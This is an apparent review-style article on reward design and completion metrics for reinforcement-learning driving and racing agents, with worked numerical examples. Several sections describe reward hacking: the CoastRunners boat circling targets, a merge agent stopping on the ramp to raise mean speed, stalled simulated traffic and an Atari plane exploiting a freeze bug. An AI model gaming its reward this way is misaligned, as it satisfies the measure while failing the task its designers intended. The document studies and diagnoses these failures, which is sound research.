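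The reply is plausible, but the survey leaves it to future work to demonstrate that agents can learn from rewards that pass the first three checks. Such rewards may also cause numerical trouble. Knox's slides list clipping among the pitfalls, with the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arrival. If the training code limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1, a common precaution, the two become equal in size. The objection matters little for comparing agents that have finished training, because a score used only for comparison doesn't have to work for training and can penalize crashes as heavily as people would.

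To avoid arbitrary weights, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money so that the reward's terms can be added directly. Some of these values already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure that agencies use to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against their cost.

### Shaping and tuning by trial and error

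Thirteen publications clearly used shaping, and another two arguably did. The shaping terms included penalties for getting close to other vehicles and for having the turn signal on. It is usually easy to think of a situation where such a term gives the wrong incentive. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Of the eight shaped rewards studied in detail, only two came from papers that acknowledged the shaping.

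All eight teams told Knox and colleagues that they tuned their rewards by trial and error. Knox and colleagues accept this when the tuning applies to a separate shaping reward, which is meant only to help the agent learn, or when watching an agent changes the designer's mind about what good driving is. They object to changing the definition of the task so that a particular algorithm does well at it.

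*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters. The task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 of these functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores, then changed a setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again.

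The rankings were almost unrelated. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For a smaller set of 107 functions, tested with four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these functions, the algorithm DDQN accumulated a true score of about 232,000 over training, while A2C accumulated 107.

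A reward that one team tuned for its own algorithm may be nearly useless for another team's, so comparing the two algorithms on that reward is weak evidence of which is better. Tests that remove one component of an algorithm have the same weakness. If the designers tuned the reward with the component in place, performance may drop without it simply because the reward no longer suits the algorithm.

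Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience design rewards for the same task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that worked much better with some standard algorithm. Of all 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts. They usually went wrong by scoring each state by how good it seemed, without considering how the scores would add up. One participant gave +0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, a seemingly reasonable reward for a halfway stage, and the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. A lane-centering bonus can go wrong in the same way. This evidence comes from a single toy task, but a driving reward has more terms to get wrong, and nobody can compute its best policy to check it.

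### Later audits and automated tests

Later reviews have found the same structure. Abouelazm and colleagues report that most driving rewards still add up their terms, with no way to give safety priority when terms conflict. The only validation method they found was the eight sanity checks, which they consider hard to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving. They suggest that software that generates dangerous traffic situations could be a first step towards automating validation. Delavari and colleagues call poorly shaped rewards a pervasive limitation and complain that a single sum hides trade-offs that a real car would have to handle separately. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) adds that having a language model write the reward does not solve this, because the model's code still combines the terms into one number.

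Other researchers have turned parts of the preference test into tools. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward as a small state machine and uses a program to search a combined model of the vehicle and the reward for violations of stated rules. One rule is that after a collision, other reward terms must not make up for the lost safety reward. If the search finds a violation, it returns the sequence of events that led to it, so the designer can fix the reward before training.

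The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), extends the test from one pair of drives to many. A person says which drive is better in each pair, and the coefficient measures how often the reward agrees. If there are no ties, with $P$ pairs in agreement and $Q$ in disagreement, it is

$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tried it on 11 practitioners who were tuning eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. All of them could see the total reward for each recorded landing, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny and the standard errors close to 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The coefficient also depends on the person's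 judgements. If the stated preferences don't reflect what that person really believes, a high value will be misleading.

Trial and error is now partly automated. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, an algorithm trains an agent on it, and the model revises the reward based on the results. One of these systems, CARD, first checks that a new reward ranks successful attempts above failed ones. For driving, *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) evaluates candidate rewards by the success rate of the agents trained on them. This avoids using a reward's own scores to evaluate it, but it does not prevent the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found, because the success rate still depends on a particular learning algorithm.

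### From a reward to a trained agent

These calculations don't predict what an agent will learn. In all nine rewards from the survey, the successful drive has the highest total, so an agent that could always finish would have no reason to crash under any of them. Under the CARLA reward, a crash halfway forfeits the 500 points that the rest of the route would have earned, which is in effect a collision penalty. This penalty shrinks as the car approaches its destination, and ten metres from the end it is only 10 points. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published agents, and they suspect that trial and error had removed them.

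A reward can also pass the test and still be a poor guide, because the test covers only the drives someone thought of. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two hand-written policies for simulated humanoid robots, one hopping backwards and the other rocking in place, earned about as much as high-scoring trained agents on rewards meant for walking and crawling. Someone who had compared only a walking robot with a fallen one might well have missed both problems.

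A completion measure can also fail a preference test. Knox and colleagues imagine one car that always stops halfway through its trip and another that finishes half its trips and never starts the rest. Both cars average 50% progress, but the researchers would much rather use a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them off halfway.

Only the loophole check starts from a trained agent. The tester takes a recorded drive in which the agent shows a bad habit, changes as little as possible to remove the habit, and computes the total reward for both versions. If the original drive has the higher total, the reward probably encourages the habit.

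## Trained agents that scored well and failed the task

The best-known example of a reward encouraging bad behavior comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play it. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

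The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course in the normal way. The second comparison is more damaging to the score as a measure, because it shows that the score ranks circling above racing, whereas the 20% margin might only mean that the human players were mediocre.

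The boat could keep scoring by circling only because the targets reappeared. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, think many such cases arise because designers misjudge how small rewards accumulate, as with the centering bonus that favoured agent B on the invented track. A count of finished races would have shown immediately that the boat was failing the task.

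### Stopping on the ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately produced failures of this kind in four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. For each task, they wrote a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, and one or more proxy rewards that differ from it. They trained agents on a proxy and scored them by the true reward.

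In the merge scenario, cars on a ramp join a highway. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which each goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets close to the car in front. The agent sets the acceleration of the remaining few. It observes their positions and speeds, and those of the cars immediately ahead and behind. The true reward is higher for shorter commutes and gentler acceleration. One proxy replaces commute time with the mean speed of all the cars, which seems harmless.

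Agents with small neural networks merged onto the highway and slowed its traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there. This raised the mean speed, because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down for merging cars.

In an invented example with 20 cars, the highway traffic moves at 22 m/s if the ramp car merges and 25 m/s if it stays put. Merging gives a mean speed of 22 m/s. Stopping gives a mean of 23.75 m/s, with 19 cars at 25 m/s and the ramp car at zero. The 19 drivers each save about five seconds per kilometre, but the ramp car never arrives. With $N$ cars, stopping gives the higher mean whenever merging would slow the traffic by more than $1/N$, which is 5% here.

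Average commute time reveals the stopped car only if it includes cars still on the road. An average over completed trips would omit the stopped car and improve from 45 seconds to 40.

Pan and colleagues sort their proxies by how they depart from the true reward. A misweighted proxy has the right aims in the wrong proportions. What they call an ontological error substitutes a different quantity for the same aim, and an error of scope measures the right thing in too small an area. They tried four traffic proxies:

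| Proxy | Kind of error | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Mean speed in place of commute time | Substituted measure | Yes, suddenly |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Narrowed scope | Yes, suddenly |

As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the study's nine proxies, and for four of those it dropped suddenly at a certain network size. Depending on the task, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Because of the sudden drops, testing a reward on a small network first can miss the failure, as such a trial would have shown a car that merged. In traffic, when the agent could set its acceleration in smaller increments, the true reward also fell while the proxy reward stayed about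 the same.

One of the researchers also labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, leaving out the ambiguous ones. Among the merge policies, 7 of 23 trained on mean speed were problematic, as were 9 of 16 trained on speed near the merge. These shares depend on which network sizes the team chose to train, so they don't estimate how often such failures happen in general.

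The team then tried to identify the problematic policies without using the true reward. They compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, although counting the cars that left the ramp would have been simpler. For the mean-speed proxy, the trusted policy was a network with a single hidden layer of four units. Two of the three detectors did little better than chance, giving a problematic policy a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one 53% and 55% of the time. The third did so 71% of the time.

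Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reran the merge task with five random seeds. The median true reward (closer to zero is better) was −2,280 for a policy that imitates the human-driver model, −57,380 for an agent trained on mean speed, and −930 for one trained on the true reward. In their version, the stopped car also blocks the cars behind it on the ramp, and all their commute times grow until the simulation ends, so the −57,380 figure probably depends on when the simulation stopped. Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned the training settings to make sure the failure occurred, so the experiment is better evidence of how bad the result can be than of how likely it is.

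Researchers still use the task as a test, for instance in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). Some newer merging rewards include terms that would penalise a stopped car. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) penalises the time vehicles spend below a minimum speed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) includes task completion directly in the reward, through an indicator with a weight of 0.3 that switches on when the car has merged.

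### Why a good proxy stops working

These failures are usually called reward hacking, but the term is hard to define. It requires more than low true reward after training on a proxy. If a designer rewarded long commutes and the agent produced them, nobody would call that reward hacking, because the reward was never a sensible proxy for good traffic.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define the term relative to a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. Let $R$ be the true reward at each step and $\tilde R$ the proxy. The proxy is reasonable if the two have a positive correlation $r$ over the states $s$ and actions $a$ that occur under the reference policy:

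$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-\tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-\mu}{\sigma}\right]=r>0$$

Here $\tilde\mu$ and $\mu$ are the means of the rewards under the reference policy, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Mean speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. But human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation is almost no guide to what happens when a car does, and training leads the agent into exactly those situations.

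The invented track from earlier shows the same effect with completion. A car driving like agent A collects 0.13 points per metre and loses 20 if it crashes. Beginners who drive like A but crash after 200, 400 and 800 metres would earn 6, 32 and 84 points, so among them reward and distance agree perfectly. A researcher who had seen only these agents would have good grounds for comparing drivers by reward. Then training finds agent B, which creeps 300 metres down the middle of the lane and earns 210. None of the beginners drove like that, so their results gave no warning. (Laidlaw and colleagues correlate rewards at single steps, but whole episodes are easier to follow.)

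Weak agents differ mainly in how long they drive before crashing, and those that last longer both travel farther and collect more reward. Agents that reliably stay on the road can do so in several ways, and the agent with the highest reward may not travel the farthest. The same caution applies to a benchmark score such as PDMS once planners optimise it, as a later section describes.

Under the definition, whether an agent is reward hacking depends on the reference policy. If distance is the true reward, agent B's 300 metres counts as reward hacking when the reference is the three beginners, who average 467 metres. If the reference were a driver who always crashes after 200 metres, B would be an improvement, even though it never finishes the track.

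Pan and colleagues measured a different correlation, across 30 episodes driven by a single agent, once very early in training and once when its proxy reward was highest. In most of their tasks the correlation was clearly positive, though lower for the trained agent, and reward hacking still happened. For mean speed in the merge task, the correlation was negative. Checking that an agent's high-reward episodes are also its better ones is therefore not enough, because it gives little information about how the agent compares with another that drives differently.

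Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on how far an agent can safely move away from the reference policy. Let $\Delta$ be its gain in true reward over that policy and $\tilde\Delta$ its gain in proxy reward, both in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how much the agent's states and actions differ from those of the reference policy. With $r = 0.8$, a gain of one standard deviation in the proxy guarantees a true gain only while $\chi^2$ is below about 2.8. For a car that waits on a ramp forever, $\chi^2$ is huge and the bound guarantees nothing.

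One remedy, based on the bound, is to subtract a penalty for this difference during training. In the merge task, the best version reached a true reward of −1,150, about half as negative as the reference policy's. With a quarter of that penalty weight, the true reward went back to −54,350. The researchers picked the best weight using the true reward, so someone using this method would still want a separate measure of the task.

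### Milder faults in racing and highway driving

Many reward faults leave an agent that does the task, only worse than it could. Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a realistic rally game, giving it only the forward view and the car's speed. An earlier reward for racing was $v\cos\alpha$, where $v$ is the speed and $\alpha$ is the angle between the car's heading and the road. It let the car slide along the guard rail, because a rail runs parallel to the road. Jaritz and colleagues therefore subtracted the distance $d$ from the middle of the road:

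$$R = v(\cos\alpha - d)$$

In a comparison on one track, collisions with scenery fell from 9.2 to 2.3 per kilometre and average speed fell from 106.3 to 91.4 km/h. But the agent with fewer collisions kept to the centre of the track and never learned to take bends on the inside.

The way the reward is calculated partly explains this. The speed term adds up to distance, like the progress terms described earlier, so the undiscounted total for a finished stage depends only on where the car drove. A slow drive down the centre therefore scores higher than a fast one along the racing line. Discounting favours faster driving in training, but a car that averages $d = 0.2$ on the racing line still has to go about 25% faster to earn as much per step as one that stays in the centre.

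The reward may not be the only cause, since Jaritz and colleagues also say that their network lacks anticipation. They tried a reward that penalises distance only beyond the edge of the road, which would describe the task better by leaving room for a racing line. It did worst of their three distance-based rewards, and they think this is probably because it suits the learning algorithm less well.

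They could not use track completion as a measure because their agents started from random checkpoints, and one that started halfway along could complete at most half the track. They instead reported the share of the track explored, along with speed, collisions and distance. In the main experiment, which used 29.6 km of training tracks, the average run covered 0.72 km.

Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a series of such faults in a simulated highway car. A reward for every second of forward motion produced an overcautious driver. A large reward for speed produced one that only accelerated and soon crashed. After they reduced the speed reward, the car learned to survive but kept switching between two or three empty lanes, until they added 0.3 points per step for staying in the right-hand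 lane.

In the final reward, a crash subtracts 1 point and fast driving adds 0.5 per step, so two fast steps offset a crash. As with the CARLA reward, the main deterrent is losing the rest of the episode. Srinivasan and colleagues evaluate their agents by average reward and the number of steps survived. Neither measure would reveal pointless lane changes, nor would a completion count, since a car can make them and still reach its destination.

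### Simulated road users that stall

A 2026 case involves a model that learned from recorded traffic instead of by trial and error. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, generate the motion of road users for traffic simulations. A user can steer the model towards a higher score for safety, map compliance, speed or acceleration. Each score is a negative sum of penalties, and the speed score penalises speed, so steering towards it should produce somewhat slower traffic. Lu and colleagues compared three versions:

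| Version | Gain in speed score | Road users stalled | Speed relative to recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, 40,000 training steps | +51.3 | 75.9% | 61% |
| Later comparison version, 200,000 steps | +9.5 | 65.4% | 94% |
| Main model, 200,000 steps | +8.15 | 65.1% | 94.7% |

The least trained version scores as six times as easy to steer as the main model, but it achieves this by stalling traffic. The clearer evidence is its drop to 61% of the recorded speed. The 65% of road users stalled in the other rows does not by itself indicate a problem, because a road user counts as stalled if it moves less than 0.1 metres in a step, which presumably includes many parked and waiting vehicles. Steering the main model five times as hard had a similar but milder effect, raising its gain to 14.1 and lowering its speed to 89.1% of the recorded speed.

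Lu and colleagues call the early result reward hacking, though one could argue that the model did what it was trained to do, since a stationary car gets the best possible score on a speed penalty. The score was a poor measure of whether users could steer the traffic and keep it realistic.

### A flawed reward or failed training

A stationary car can result from a bad reward or from training that went wrong, and fixing the reward won't help in the second case. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy reward misspecified if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the best policy for the true reward. One bad agent doesn't show that the proxy is misspecified, because the agent may be far from the best policy for that proxy.

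Comparing rewards, as with agent B on the invented track, gives the quickest evidence of whether the fault is in the reward or the training. The stopped car on the ramp produces a higher mean speed than a merging car does, so the fault there is in the reward. The fault in Khanzada and Kwon's creeping variant was in the training.

The merge experiment contains two further controls. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward, and its score of −930 shows that their method could learn to handle the merge when rewarded for doing so. They also started training from the policy that imitates human drivers, so inexperience cannot explain why the agent failed. It drove reasonably at first and stopped doing so during training.

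Training an agent for longer or using a larger network can help show whether a flawed reward or too little training caused the failure. If the proxy reward rises while the task measure falls, the reward is probably at fault, but if both rise, the earlier agent was probably just undertrained. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks still led to higher true game scores, because the plane survived longer and passed more checkpoints. The stalled road users also seem to have been undertrained, since the versions with 200,000 steps did not stall in the same way. But those versions had other changes, including extra map information, so longer training may not fully explain the difference.

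A third possibility is a fault in the simulator. Some of the Atari agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on, so they stayed alive without flying anywhere. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. It puts gaming a training signal and breaking the intended limits of an environment in separate categories, but says the categories overlap. The frozen plane fits both, since either fixing the bug or rewarding distance flown would have removed the incentive to stay frozen.

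*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists symptoms for a first diagnosis. Reward that rises while the task measure does not improve suggests reward hacking, while unstable or impossible learning suggests an error in what the agent observes. Reward hacking can be spotted this way only if the task measure is logged separately from the reward, as the text advises. Early in training, rising reward without task improvement is not conclusive, because an agent may well learn to stay in its lane long before it can finish a route.

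It is unclear from the published results how much the reward contributed to the rally car agent's failure. Someone could find out by driving the racing line by hand and checking whether that earns a higher discounted reward than the trained agent's driving.

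## Counting completed sectors, laps and routes

Completion measures record how much of the task a car finished, regardless of its reward. The score also depends on where the sector boundaries lie and whether a car may continue after a crash. Under different rules, a car that crashes once, 370 metres into a 1,000-metre lap, can score anywhere from 0% to 95%.

### What each measure counts

The simplest measure in racing is progress along the track. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing via Trajectory Guidance* (2026) defines lap progress as the percentage of the track that the car covers before it collides or leaves it, with 100% for a full lap. *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) records the largest proportion of the track that the agent covers in an episode.

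Other studies count whole laps. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (Evans, Trumpp and colleagues, 2024) simulates one-tenth-scale racing cars and divides the number of completed laps by the number attempted. It also reports average progress, which can be much higher than the completion rate because a car that crashes just before the finish line is credited with almost a full lap of progress but no completed lap.

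City driving is usually measured by the route, and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* averages route completion over all routes. A run continues after a collision, but it ends early if the agent strays more than 30 metres from the route, takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, or takes too long overall. If a traffic scenario blocks the car for four minutes, the simulator clears the way so the car can continue. In the example on CARLA's page, an agent runs a red light and later leaves its 531-metre route, so its route completion is 25.4%. The red light lowers its driving score but not its route completion.

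A success rate classes each attempt as a success or a failure. In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025), an episode succeeds if the agent reaches the goal. Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 routes in CARLA, is stricter. According to *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), a route counts as a success only if the car finishes it with no infraction other than driving too slowly.

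| Measure | What counts as failure | After a failure | What researchers average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors completed, with restarts | An infraction within the sector | The car restarts at the next sector | Yes or no for each sector |
| Lap progress | A crash or leaving the track | The attempt is over | Share of the lap covered |
| Laps completed | Any crash before the line | A new lap begins | Yes or no for each lap |
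| Route completion in CARLA | Leaving the route, getting stuck or running out of time | The next route begins | Share of each route covered |
| Goal reached | Ending anywhere else | A new episode begins | Yes or no for each episode |
| Success without infraction | Not finishing, or any listed infraction | The next attempt begins | Yes or no for each attempt |

### Learn-to-Race and the restart rule

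*Learn-to-Race* is a racing simulator and benchmark with models of real circuits. Herman, Francis and colleagues (2021) defined success on it as completing three laps from a standing start. They measured partial success by Episode Completion Percentage, the share of the episode that the car completed. An episode ended early if at least two wheels left the drivable area or the car made too little progress.

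Francis, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learn-to-Race Challenge 2022*, replaced this measure for a competition with 46 teams. In their experience it varied too much, because a lap is so long. One lap of the Thruxton circuit is 3.8 km, while the original CARLA benchmark had only 4.3 km of road in total. They divided each track into a fixed number of sectors, which they call segments, and defined

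$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{completed sectors}}{\text{all sectors}} \times 100\%$$

An infraction ends the current episode. The car commits one if two of its wheels leave the drivable area, if it hits an object, or if it makes too little progress, for example by getting stuck. The evaluation then resumes with the car stationary at the start of the next sector. A car that completes a sector drives on into the next one at whatever speed it has. (The paper also calls a whole lap an episode, but a lap with a restart contains more than one run.) Each failed sector contains exactly one infraction, so

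$$\text{success rate} + \frac{\text{infractions}}{\text{all sectors}} \times 100\% = 100\%$$

With restarts, the score no longer depends on where on the lap a mistake happens. Suppose a track has ten sectors and a car always goes off in the second. Over one lap, the old rule gives it less than 20% and the new rule gives it 90%. If it always goes off in the ninth instead, the old rule gives it between 80% and 90%, and the new rule still gives it 90%.

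The success rate also varies less by chance than the share of sectors completed before the first failure. If a car has a 90% chance of completing each sector, independently of the others, its success rate averages 90% with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, while the share completed before the first failure averages 59% with a standard deviation of 38 points.

The drawback is that a restart helps the car, which skips the rest of the failed sector and enters the next one from a standstill. An agent that can complete one sector from a standing start but always enters the following one too fast and crashes would fail every other sector and score 50%, though it could never drive two sectors in a row.

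In the first stage of the challenge, at Thruxton, the organisers ranked entries by success rate and used average speed to break ties. Of the 23 single-camera entries on the leaderboard, 12 completed every sector, at average speeds from 36 to 152 km/h. Another entry averaged 118 km/h, faster than nine of those twelve, but came last because it completed only half of the sectors. The second stage used an unfamiliar circuit in Las Vegas, where one of the teams that had completed every sector at Thruxton completed none but still averaged 31 km/h. Average speed is therefore hard to interpret without the completion figure.

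The infraction counts on the leaderboard are harder to interpret. All the first-stage success rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests ten sectors. If each failed sector counted as one infraction, an entry at 50% would have five infractions and an entry at 70% would have three. But the entry at 50% has six, and one of the entries at 70% has one. Francis and colleagues define the total as covering an hour of practice in the second stage, so the column may not count failed sectors at all.

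### How sector length changes the score

The table shows scores for a car that crashes 370 metres into a 1,000-metre lap. The scores in the last column apply if the car restarts at the next sector and drives the rest of the lap cleanly.

| Equal sectors | Share completed before the crash | Share completed with a restart |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 30% | 90% |
| 20 | 35% | 95% |

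Without a restart, shorter sectors bring the score closer to 37%, the share of the track the car drove. With a restart, they bring it closer to 100%, wherever the crash happened. A success rate of 90% means one crash per lap on a track with ten sectors and two on a track with twenty, so the rate is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the number of sectors.

The boundaries also determine how much of the track the car skips. With two or four sectors, this car restarts at 500 metres and skips a difficult bend at 460. With ten or twenty, it restarts at 400 metres and has to drive the bend. If it crashes there too, its score falls to 80% with ten sectors or 90% with twenty, whereas with two or four sectors it still has only one crash.

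### Comparing agents trained on different rewards

A study that compares rewards needs a measure that doesn't depend on them. *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* (Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan, 2021) compared six rewards for a simulated one-tenth-scale car. All six give 1 for completing a lap and −1 for a crash, but they differ in what they add along the way. The same completed lap could earn 1 with nothing added, 1.5 with the reward for distance, and less than 1 with the penalty for steering.

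They therefore tested each agent over 1,000 laps with randomly placed obstacles and reported lap times and completion rates. Some of the rewards use the track's centre line as a reference, and others use the minimum-curvature line, a smoother path that needs less steering.

| Added at each step | Average lap time | Laps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1 s | 99.8% |
| Distance along the centre line | 10.0 s | 95.8% |
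| Distance along the minimum-curvature line | 9.9 s | 98.3% |
| Speed along the centre line, minus distance from it | 9.4 s | 99.9% |
| Speed along the minimum-curvature line, minus distance from it | 8.8 s | 94.3% |
| Penalty for steering | 10.2 s | 97.0% |

(The paper's text gives the 99.9% to distance along the centre line, so the table may have two entries swapped.)

Evans and colleagues favour the reward that produced the fastest laps. But the agent trained with it failed on 57 laps in 1,000, against 2 for the agent trained with nothing added to the reward. Whether the extra speed is worth the extra failures depends on the race. If laps are independent, the faster agent has a 56% chance of completing ten in a row, compared with 98% for the slower one.

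Episode reward can also rank the worse agent higher. In *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2023) compared two rewards on four tracks with a top speed of 6 m/s. Their baseline gives up to 1 per step for speed along the track, minus the distance from the centre line. Trajectory-aided learning rewards the agent for choosing speed and steering close to those of a classical planner, and gives at most 0.2 per step. The baseline agents earned more reward per episode, which Evans et al. attribute to scaling. Yet they completed less than 25% of their laps on three of the tracks, while the trajectory-aided agents completed more than 75% on all four. Multiplying the trajectory-aided totals by five would put the two rewards on a similar scale without changing how the agents drove.

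The size of that gap is uncertain. In a separate experiment on the Spanish track, one of the three where the baseline did badly, the same paper reports completion rates of 50% and 60% at the same top speed. The baseline agents also had slightly faster laps, but a lap that ends in a crash has no time, so the average leaves out the laps on which the car was going too fast.

The F1TENTH comparison by Evans and colleagues adds a third reward, for progress along the centre line. During training, average progress levelled off at about 90% of a lap with the trajectory-aided reward, 70% with the reward for speed and position, and 50% with the progress reward. In tests of ten laps from random starting points, the progress agents had low completion rates on every track. They completed the least even though their reward was the most similar to the completion measure. Evans and colleagues point out that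 a progress reward gives the agent little information about speed, which matters a great deal when a car approaches a bend.

Completion measures also work for drivers that have no reward. *Solving Learn-to-Race Autonomous Racing Challenge by Planning in Latent Space* (Beohar, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator's reward as proportional to speed, with a penalty of at least 25 for driving off the road. The challenge organisers did not rank entries by this reward. The best entries on the unfamiliar circuit relied on classical controllers or hand-written rules, so they had no training reward to compare.

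Even when all the agents share a reward, it may not follow completion. For *FAST*, researchers trained some racing agents from scratch and others with help from older driving policies. In early trials, some cars got into difficulty on tight bends and moved one step forward and one step back, over and over. The default reward paid for speed and did not penalise reversing, so the researchers made the reward negative whenever the car was not progressing. These are the results on one track, in episodes of up to 150 seconds:

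| Agent | Training steps | Mean reward | Mean laps | Approximate time driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper chosen from images | 10 million | 231.0 | 2.75 | 136 s |
| Helper chosen from images and text | 10 million | 229.8 | 2.14 | 137 s |
| Helper chosen from images and text | 2 million | 213.7 | 2.63 | 133 s |
| No helper | 10 million | 207.5 | 2.23 | 128 s |
| Helper chosen from images | 2 million | 160.2 | 2.27 | 98 s |

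The agent with the second-highest reward completed the fewest laps, apparently because the reward mostly reflected how long an agent stayed on the track. Based on the times in the last column (mean distance divided by mean speed), all five agents earned roughly 1.6 to 1.7 points per second. The agent in the bottom row drove slightly farther than the one with no helper, in about three-quarters of the time, and earned 23% less. Lap counts varied a lot between episodes, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.2 laps, so the exact order is not certain. The researchers concluded that the reward needed improvement.

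### Loose and strict definitions of success

Delavari and colleagues describe success rate as the percentage of episodes or routes completed without failure, but papers disagree about what a failure is. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, simulate a car stuck behind two slow vehicles on a highway. An attempt succeeds if the car overtakes the front vehicle and stays ahead of it. If the car then crashes or leaves its lane, the attempt still counts as a success, and the crash counts toward a separate collision rate. One of their agents had a success rate of 100% and a collision rate of 5%. If a success also had to be free of collisions, its success rate would be 95%.

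*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) defines success much more strictly. The car must reach its destination within 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, without a collision, a lane violation, or driving off the road or the wrong way. Crossing a lane marking ends the episode immediately. Khanzada and Kwon ran 50 episodes for each combination of town, route, method and traffic density. Before any training on a task reward, their agent succeeded in 73% of attempts in an unfamiliar town. This can't be compared directly with the 100% success rate on the highway, because the highway test would pass a car that crashed after overtaking, while *InDRiVE* would fail one that touched a lane marking just short of its destination.

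Khanzada and Kwon define success as driving a fixed stretch of road from start to end. This definition is lenient in that the agent receives no directions, so they caution against reading the success rate as a measure of navigation.

*Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) counts an episode as a success if it finishes without a collision, however far the car gets. Another of the highway agents tested by Zhang and colleagues never overtook and never collided. Its success rate is 0% by their definition and would be 100% if every episode without a collision counted as a success.

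That agent also earned more reward (26.8) than a hand-written controller that overtook every time (24.7). The speed term in the reward is about 0.13 at 10 m/s, 0.2 at 12.5 m/s and 1 at 15 m/s, so overtaking adds little reward unless the car then speeds up. The controller averaged 11.5 m/s.

The rules for leaving the track also differ. A car in Learn-to-Race fails when two wheels leave the drivable area, but *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* counts a car in *Gran Turismo 7* as off the track when any tyre leaves the surface.

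### What the counts leave out

A completed sector or route is weak evidence of speed. The entries with perfect scores at Thruxton differed in speed by a factor of four, and a Bench2Drive route can count as a success even if the car holds up traffic. Bench2Drive therefore reports efficiency separately. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the benchmark compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 evenly spaced checkpoints and averages the results.

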